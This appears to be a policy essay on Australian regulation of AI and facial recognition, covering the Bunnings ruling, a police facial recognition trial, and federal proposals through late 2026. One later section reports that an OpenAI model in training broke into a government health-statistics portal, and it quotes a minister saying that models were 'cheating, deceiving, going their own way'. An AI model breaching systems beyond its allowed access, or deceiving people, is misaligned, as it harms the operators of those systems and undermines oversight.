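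Microsoft had an interest in the outcome. UTS funded the project, and the report acknowledges a Microsoft donation of unstated size to the university's Technology for Social Good program. A Microsoft policy director sat on the project's 11-member expert group, alongside a NSW Police executive, a Home Affairs official and human rights lawyers. The group advised on the report but did not have to endorse it. Microsoft had already restricted its own sales of facial recognition, so it could benefit from a law that limited its competitors. None of this shows that the company shaped the proposal, and the ban on high-risk uses would limit its market too.

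### The Bunnings case

According to the Human Technology Institute, the federal Attorney-General's review of the Privacy Act endorsed a risk assessment approach to facial recognition in principle in February 2023 and referred positively to the Model Law. No Australian parliament appears to have enacted any part of the Model Law since then, and at the end of 2026 retailers were still subject to the general rules of the Privacy Act. Santow does not seem to have commented in the press on the events of 2026, so the comparisons below apply the 2022 text and are not his own statements.

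Bunnings, Australia's largest hardware retailer, used facial recognition in 62 stores at various times between 2018 and 2021 to look for repeat offenders. In November 2024 the Privacy Commissioner found that it had breached the Privacy Act, and Bunnings asked the Administrative Review Tribunal to review the decision. White & Case's *Australia Privacy Update* dates the tribunal's ruling to 4 February 2026. As the OAIC explained, the tribunal agreed that Bunnings had not given customers proper notice and should have done a "formal, structured and documented" risk assessment. But it overturned the finding on consent, because the Act's exceptions allowed Bunnings to scan people without consent for the limited purpose of fighting retail crime and protecting staff and customers.

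The OAIC's *Privacy Commissioner statement on Administrative Review Tribunal's Bunnings decision* gives the tribunal's reasons. Bunnings had a serious problem with repeat offenders, its stores were large and unusually laid out, and it sold axes, screwdrivers and drills that people could use as weapons. The company also had protections to limit and secure the data. The commissioner chose not to appeal, as MLex's *Australian tribunal's Bunnings ruling won't be appealed, privacy watchdog says* (2026) reported on 5 March.

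On 1 December 2026 Bunnings announced it would introduce facial recognition in most of its Australian stores, starting with South Australia in February 2027. The system will compare every visitor with a watchlist and, Bunnings said, delete the data within two seconds if there is no match. Information Age reported that the company recorded 8,066 threatening, aggressive or violent events in its stores in 2025–26. The figure does not show how many of those events facial recognition would have prevented.

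The Model Law would stop users of facial recognition from relying on the Privacy Act's exceptions, which were Bunnings' best argument. Its stores would be rated an extreme risk for location, so the company would have to rebut the presumption of high risk or ask the regulator for authorisation. Davis and colleagues expressly left authorisation open to companies trying to prevent theft. But Bunnings would still need consent, and a watchlist is not much use if a violent offender can decline the scan. The outline allows scanning without consent in rare circumstances, such as some police work, but does not say whether a retailer could qualify. The national rollout would therefore probably be illegal without special permission. If the tribunal struck the right balance, the Model Law is too strict on this point.

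### The July 2026 guidance

The OAIC updated its guidance for retailers on 29 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Information Commissioner issued updated guidance on privacy requirements for facial recognition technology* (2026). In its *Privacy essentials checklist for considering facial recognition in physical settings*, the OAIC tells retailers to consider whether the technology suits their situation, what the alternatives are and whether the benefits justify the loss of privacy. If they then reasonably believe an exception applies, they can use the technology without consent, subject to their other duties. Under the guidance, retailers "should" first conduct a privacy impact assessment, according to Inside Retail's *Retailers gain ‘clarity’ around facial recognition technology rules*.

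These questions are close to the Model Law's test of justification, and retailers assess themselves in both cases. The main difference is that the Model Law would make the assessment compulsory, put it on a public register and start from a presumption against scanning in shops. The OAIC told Information Age that it had no role in approving Bunnings' plans, and that other retailers should not treat the ruling as approval.

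More cases are likely. Hawkesbury Gazette's *Is your supermarket scanning your face?* (2026) reported in September that Coles and Woolworths were running facial recognition trials, which makes the Model Law's supermarket example much less hypothetical. Kmart is also contesting a 2025 finding against its use of facial recognition, and the tribunal will hear that case in early 2027. Biometric Update's *Australia's OAIC rules on Kmart's use of facial recognition* reported that the system scanned everyone entering 28 stores.

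Both sides can cite public opinion. The OAIC's *Privacy Commissioner publishes updated guidance on facial recognition in retail spaces* says that 45% of Australians now see facial recognition as one of the biggest privacy risks they face, up from 27% in 2023. *Retailers welcome WA’s facial recognition tech trail* (Kelly, 2026) reports that 81% of respondents in a poll commissioned by the Australian Retail Council, an industry body, supported using it to identify people who had threatened shop staff with a weapon. Both findings can be true because the industry's question described a dangerous offender and did not mention the thousands of other shoppers the cameras must scan to find one.

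### The police van in Western Australia

In June 2026 Western Australia's police began trialling live facial recognition, using a marked van and a system from the Japanese company NEC. According to McConvey (2026, *Western Australia privacy commissioner not consulted on police facial recognition trial*), they did not consult the state's privacy commissioner first. In August the commissioner's office and Aboriginal advocates called the consultation rushed and inadequate (Burt, 2026, *Western Australia Police criticized for cutting corners on LFR consultation, PIA*). Under the Model Law, the police would have needed the regulator's approval and a face warrant before scanning anyone.

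By September the police had made 900,000 scans and claimed a "tangible increase in community safety", according to *Western Australia Police claim LFR trial success after 900K scans* (McConvey, 2026). The number of scans measures how widely they used the system, not how accurate it was. At the 1% error rate in the Sydney Airport example, 900,000 scans would produce 9,000 wrong results.

A federal version of the Model Law might not have changed this trial. Davis and colleagues noted that each Australian government is generally responsible for regulating its own agencies, and they asked the states to pass matching laws or give the federal Parliament the necessary power. Without that cooperation, a federal act could cover Bunnings but would probably not apply to the police van.

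## What has Santow argued since 2021, and what has Australia done?

Santow argues that AI is already regulated, because laws on negligence, privacy, discrimination and consumer protection apply whether or not a computer is involved. But he thinks these laws have gaps and that regulators do not enforce them consistently against AI, so he also wants a general law for high-risk uses. He has made this case mostly through HTI, often in submissions written with colleagues. The federal government moved towards such a law in 2023 and 2024, dropped it in 2025, and proposed a different one in 2026. By early December 2026, Australia still had no general AI law.

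### The laws Australia already has

In 2023 Ed Husic, then the minister responsible for technology, consulted the public on "safe and responsible AI". The consultation was not binding, but Husic said the era of self-regulation was over and that new rules should focus on "high-risk elements". HTI responded with a submission and an essay in The Conversation. The blog Your Democracy reproduced the essay in its post *regulations to give it more teeth*.

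HTI argued that existing law already applies to AI, and that technology executives are "plain wrong" to imply otherwise when they ask for regulation. For example, someone who advises people on health insurance may not take secret commissions, whether or not the advice comes from AI. HTI thought weak enforcement was a large part of the problem. It called for an update to privacy law as the starting point, and for an AI Commissioner to give expert advice to government and business, much like the office the Commission had proposed in 2021. It wanted Australians to have protection at least as effective as the European Union's draft AI Act, but did not think Australia should copy that Act.

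The insurance example is an easy case, because someone knowingly took the commission. It is harder when a bank's model gives one ethnic group lower scores. Discrimination law applies to the bank, but the customer has to suspect discrimination and then prove it, and even the bank may not know it is happening. Existing law can therefore apply to AI and still do little for the people it is meant to protect.

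### The guardrails and the "third way"

In September 2024 the federal industry department proposed ten mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings. Developers and users of these systems would have had to manage risks, test the systems, keep records, allow for human oversight and give people a way to challenge outcomes. The proposal also covered the most advanced general-purpose models, because nobody can foresee all their uses. The department asked whether to put the guardrails into existing laws, a framework law or a single AI act.

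HTI chose the framework law in its October 2024 submission. Davis, Sacher and Santow (2025) developed the idea in *Submission to the Productivity Commission*, written in September 2025 for an inquiry by the government's economic advisory body. They called the framework law a "third way" between the permissive approach of the US federal government and the detailed rules of the EU's AI Act.

A framework law sets default definitions and rules, which other laws can depart from where they have good reason. Parliament could define AI risk once, for example, and employment, consumer and privacy laws would then use the same definition unless they needed their own. Davis and colleagues wanted the law to contain:

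- a clear objective
- a definition of risk and a process for assessing it
- a duty on developers and users to take reasonable steps to reduce risks
- a presumption that whoever is responsible for a decision made using AI is legally liable for its effects
- enforcement, including oversight by the relevant regulators.

The risk assessment would weigh benefits as well as harms and would depend on context, so AI in policing would rate as riskier than AI in a computer game. It would also consider safeguards, including any effective regulation that already applied.

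Suppose a hospital uses an AI tool to decide which emergency patients to see first, and the tool sends a seriously ill man to the back of the queue. Under the framework, both the developer and the hospital would have had to take reasonable steps to prevent this. The hospital would be presumed liable for the decision and could not simply blame the software, although it could try to rebut the presumption.

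The presumption of liability and the preference for laws that do not single out a technology both come from the Commission's 2021 report. Other parts of Santow's position have changed. In 2021 the Commission left impact assessments voluntary for companies, but by 2025 he and his colleagues wanted companies to have binding duties to reduce the risks of high-risk AI. An AI Commissioner, proposed in 2021 and 2023, is not among the 2025 recommendations, which would instead give existing regulators more skills, money and powers.

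### Who answers for AI inside a company?

The liability presumption puts responsibility on whoever makes the decision, usually a company or agency, and leaves that organisation to decide which of its staff must answer for the system. HTI covered this in a 2024 guide for company directors, written with the Australian Institute of Company Directors. The guide treats AI as a matter for the board, which should know who in management is responsible for it.

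HTI also wants companies to involve their workers early. Its research with the polling firm Essential found that workers have a nuanced view of AI's benefits, and that leaving them out of decisions about AI makes failure and mistrust more likely. This is plausible, because the people who do a job often know where a new tool will go wrong.

But some of the figures Davis and colleagues used to support the point are weaker than they look. They wrote that organisations that engage their workers on AI see "4.6 times higher top worker performance". The figure comes from a 2019 Salesforce survey, which found that employees who are heard are 4.6 times more likely to *feel* empowered to do their best work. As they describe it, the survey was not about AI or measured performance.

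### Would a new law slow investment?

In August 2025 the Productivity Commission estimated that AI could add $116 billion to the Australian economy over ten years. It warned that "poorly designed regulation could stifle AI investment without improving outcomes", and recommended pausing the guardrails until a comprehensive review had found the gaps in existing law.

Industry groups agreed that existing law was enough. DIGI, which represents Google, Meta, Microsoft and Apple, said so publicly. The Tech Council of Australia made the same argument, according to *Australia’s new AI rules protect data centres, not citizens*, an opinion piece in Pearls and Irritations that cites a ministerial brief. The council's chair, Scott Farquhar, met Tim Ayres, Husic's successor as industry minister, in May 2025. Farquhar co-founded Atlassian, one of HTI's advisory partners at its launch, and Microsoft was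 a project partner. HTI disagreed with both on a question that mattered to them, which is some evidence that its partners do not dictate its positions.

The case against a new law is reasonable. A bank that uses AI already has to comply with privacy, discrimination, consumer and financial services law. Another statute would add to its legal work and might overlap with existing laws. It would also soon be out of date if it described the technology too closely.

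Davis and colleagues replied that uncertainty also deters investment. Companies have to spend heavily on AI before they see a return, and some of that money is hard to recover, so they may wait if they do not know who will be liable or what data they can use. A permissive policy also may not last, because states may fill the gap with their own rules, as NSW and Victoria were doing on workplace surveillance, or a scandal may force the federal government to reverse course. They called a review of all Australian law "Herculean" and unnecessary, and proposed a quicker review of the worst risks while work on the guardrails continued.

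They also objected that the Productivity Commission had quantified AI's benefits but not its costs. The government expected robodebt to save $1.7 billion over five years, but it led to $2.4 billion in payouts. More recently, the national auditor found that the tax office was using 43 AI models and that 74% of them had no completed data ethics assessment.

The argument about uncertainty makes sense, but the evidence for it is thin. The argument relied on research that HTI itself and the e61 Institute, an economic research group, had not yet published. The research compared three approaches and found that the one most like HTI's was best for productivity. HTI's framework would also create some uncertainty, because nobody would know exactly what "reasonable steps" are until regulators or courts decide. Davis and colleagues acknowledged that their approach depends on consistent interpretation,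 guidance and well-funded regulators.

Their examples of harm show that careless automation is expensive, which is a strong argument for regulating automated decisions of every kind but a weaker one for a law specifically about AI. They admitted that Robodebt was "not an AI system", and their other examples include faulty payroll software in Canada and the British Post Office's Horizon computer system. They also suggested that AI could add about $500 million a year to scam losses, but this seems to attribute a whole year's projected increase to AI.

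### Does regulation build trust?

Santow and his colleagues also argue that people will not take up AI if they don't trust it, and that good regulation would help people trust it. They cited a study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which only 36% of Australians were willing to trust AI and 78% worried about bad outcomes. In a poll for the Minderoo Foundation, 61% wanted regulation that was firm but balanced. When the pollsters removed that option, 64% chose strict regulation even if it meant less innovation and productivity. KPMG and Minderoo were partners of HTI at its launch, but the finding of low trust is not surprising.

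These surveys show that Australians distrust AI and want rules. They don't show that rules would make people trust it, or that distrust stops people from using it. Middleton (2026) reported in *We are walking and chewing gum at the same time* that the federal government first tried to ban public servants from using personal AI accounts for work, but gave up because so many were already using them. The head of the prime minister's department said "we can't" stop them.

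Trust probably matters more when someone else chooses to use AI on you. A public servant can check a chatbot's draft before sending it, but a welfare recipient cannot opt out of the agency's software. So the argument is most convincing for government services, where robodebt did lasting damage to public confidence.

Ministers now make a similar argument. Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for science, technology and the digital economy, told Middleton that the government could capture AI's benefits only if it could "guarantee safety and public confidence". The idea is common, and there is no evidence that he got it from HTI.

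### The National AI Plan and the Safety Institute

In December 2025 the government abandoned the guardrails and published a National AI Plan. The plan favoured voluntary guidance and targeted amendments to existing laws, according to Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026), and it created no binding duties for companies. HTI responded that the plan "commits the Government to action" and that its success would depend on how quickly the government kept its commitments.

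Charlton quoted that line with approval in his 2026 *Keynote speech to the HTI Symposium on Regulatory Certainty for AI Adoption*. He argued against a central AI authority because it would duplicate the work of existing regulators or encourage them to leave AI to someone else. He also argued against a single AI act because it could be out of date the moment Parliament passed it.

The first reason is a good one, but it applies more to a new authority than to HTI's framework law, which would rely on existing regulators. Davis and colleagues had already addressed the second in 2025, when they proposed a law about outcomes so that it would stay relevant as the technology changed. For example, a duty to take reasonable steps would still apply when a new model came out.

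The plan's main new body was the AI Safety Institute. When the Australian Government announced it, Charlton said it would work "directly with regulators" and help identify future risks. Weatherall (2026) reported in *Australia’s government has woken up to the risks of AI* that he later called it "a national testing capability". The table compares the institute with the Commission's 2021 proposal and the regulator the government proposed in November 2026.

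| | AI Safety Commissioner | AI Safety Institute | AI safety regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Proposed in 2021, never created | Established under the National AI Plan | Proposed in November 2026, needs legislation |
| Position | Independent statutory office | Technical unit within government | Created by statute, details to come |
| Main work | Advise government and business, train regulators, monitor AI's effects | Test models, identify risks, support departments and regulators | Enforce safety and security standards for frontier AI companies |
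| Penalties | None | None announced | "Significant penalties" |

The institute does much of what the Commission wanted its commissioner to do, and it too can only advise. The main difference is that a statutory commissioner would have been independent, and could have criticised a government department's AI system in public without a minister's approval. The institute looks better equipped to test advanced models, which were a much smaller concern in 2021.

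### Automated decisions by government

The government changed direction on 15 July 2026, when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced national AI standards, with legislation expected in early 2027. Baker McKenzie expected the standards to set strict requirements for the energy and water use of large data centres, strengthen artists' rights and guide responsible use of AI.

Five days later, ministers published a list of AI safety priorities that included a "digital duty of care" for AI companies, further privacy reform and a framework for automated decisions by federal agencies. The framework is closest to Santow's work. The royal commission into robodebt had recommended one, and Davis and colleagues had asked the government to act on it urgently. Attorney-General Michelle Rowland will lead the work, according to Capital Brief's *Federal government unveils AI safety priorities*.

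So far the framework is only an item on a list of priorities. The government has not published a bill or said what agencies would have to do, though the duties the Commission proposed in 2021 would be a useful starting point. Neither Santow nor HTI appears to have commented publicly on the July priorities. Agencies are already adopting AI before the framework exists. Middleton found that the public service had bought a service-wide licence for Microsoft's AI assistant, and that every department had a chief AI officer and "AI champions" to promote its use.

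### The OpenAI breach and the November mandates

In June 2026 an OpenAI model still in training broke into a government portal for health statistics. OpenAI did not tell the Australian government until September, when it sent a message to a general inbox that staff checked once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). In October a parliamentary committee on AI recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026).

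On 10 November Albanese announced that the government would legislate for an AI regulator and mandatory safeguards. Frontier AI companies operating in Australia would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls throughout development and use, and report incidents quickly, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). White reported in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* that they would also have to assess risks and keep disclosing their safety and security frameworks.

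The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review of AI cyber breaches, including one to consider criminal penalties for the worst violations. The parliamentary committee's final report in November made more than 40 recommendations, including one for an AI safety regulator. None of these was law when Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* covered the report on 24 November.

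The breach exposes a weakness in Santow's approach. The Commission's protections applied to AI-informed decisions, and HTI's framework rates risk largely by how and where people use a system. The OpenAI model was not making decisions about anyone's benefits or loan, and nobody had yet put it to use. A law that applies only after a harmful use may miss damage that a model does during training. Charlton had warned in July, Weatherall reported, that powerful models were already "cheating, deceiving, going their own way".

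HTI's framework would still have covered some of this, because its duty to take reasonable steps applies to developers as well as users. The 2024 guardrails, which HTI wanted to put into the framework law, also covered advanced general-purpose models. But none of the seven recommendations in the 2025 submission is specifically about those models, and none is for independent testing or incident reports. Santow does not seem to have answered this objection directly or commented on the November proposal.

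The government's plan, by contrast, would let a regulator inspect OpenAI's models but would do nothing for a woman whose bank uses an ordinary AI system to refuse her a loan. Australia needs laws covering both AI models and the decisions made with them, because a safe model can still be used to make an unfair decision.

Some Monash University experts quoted in The AIMN's *Monash experts* (2026) also thought the November plan was incomplete. Chetan Arora said reporting reveals a breach only after it has happened, and wanted companies to document what each AI agent may do without human approval. He also suggested making companies justify powerful agents before deploying them, much as organisations already do with privacy impact assessments. Geoff Webb wanted the law to make clear that the creators and deployers of AI systems are responsible for what the systems do. HTI's liability presumption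 would partly achieve this, but the government has not said whether its legislation will include one.

In September 2025, Davis and colleagues warned that if Australia delayed its AI laws, the government would end up writing them hastily in response to emergencies. They were partly right. Albanese announced the national standards before the government knew about the breach, but the mandates for frontier companies came two months after OpenAI reported it.
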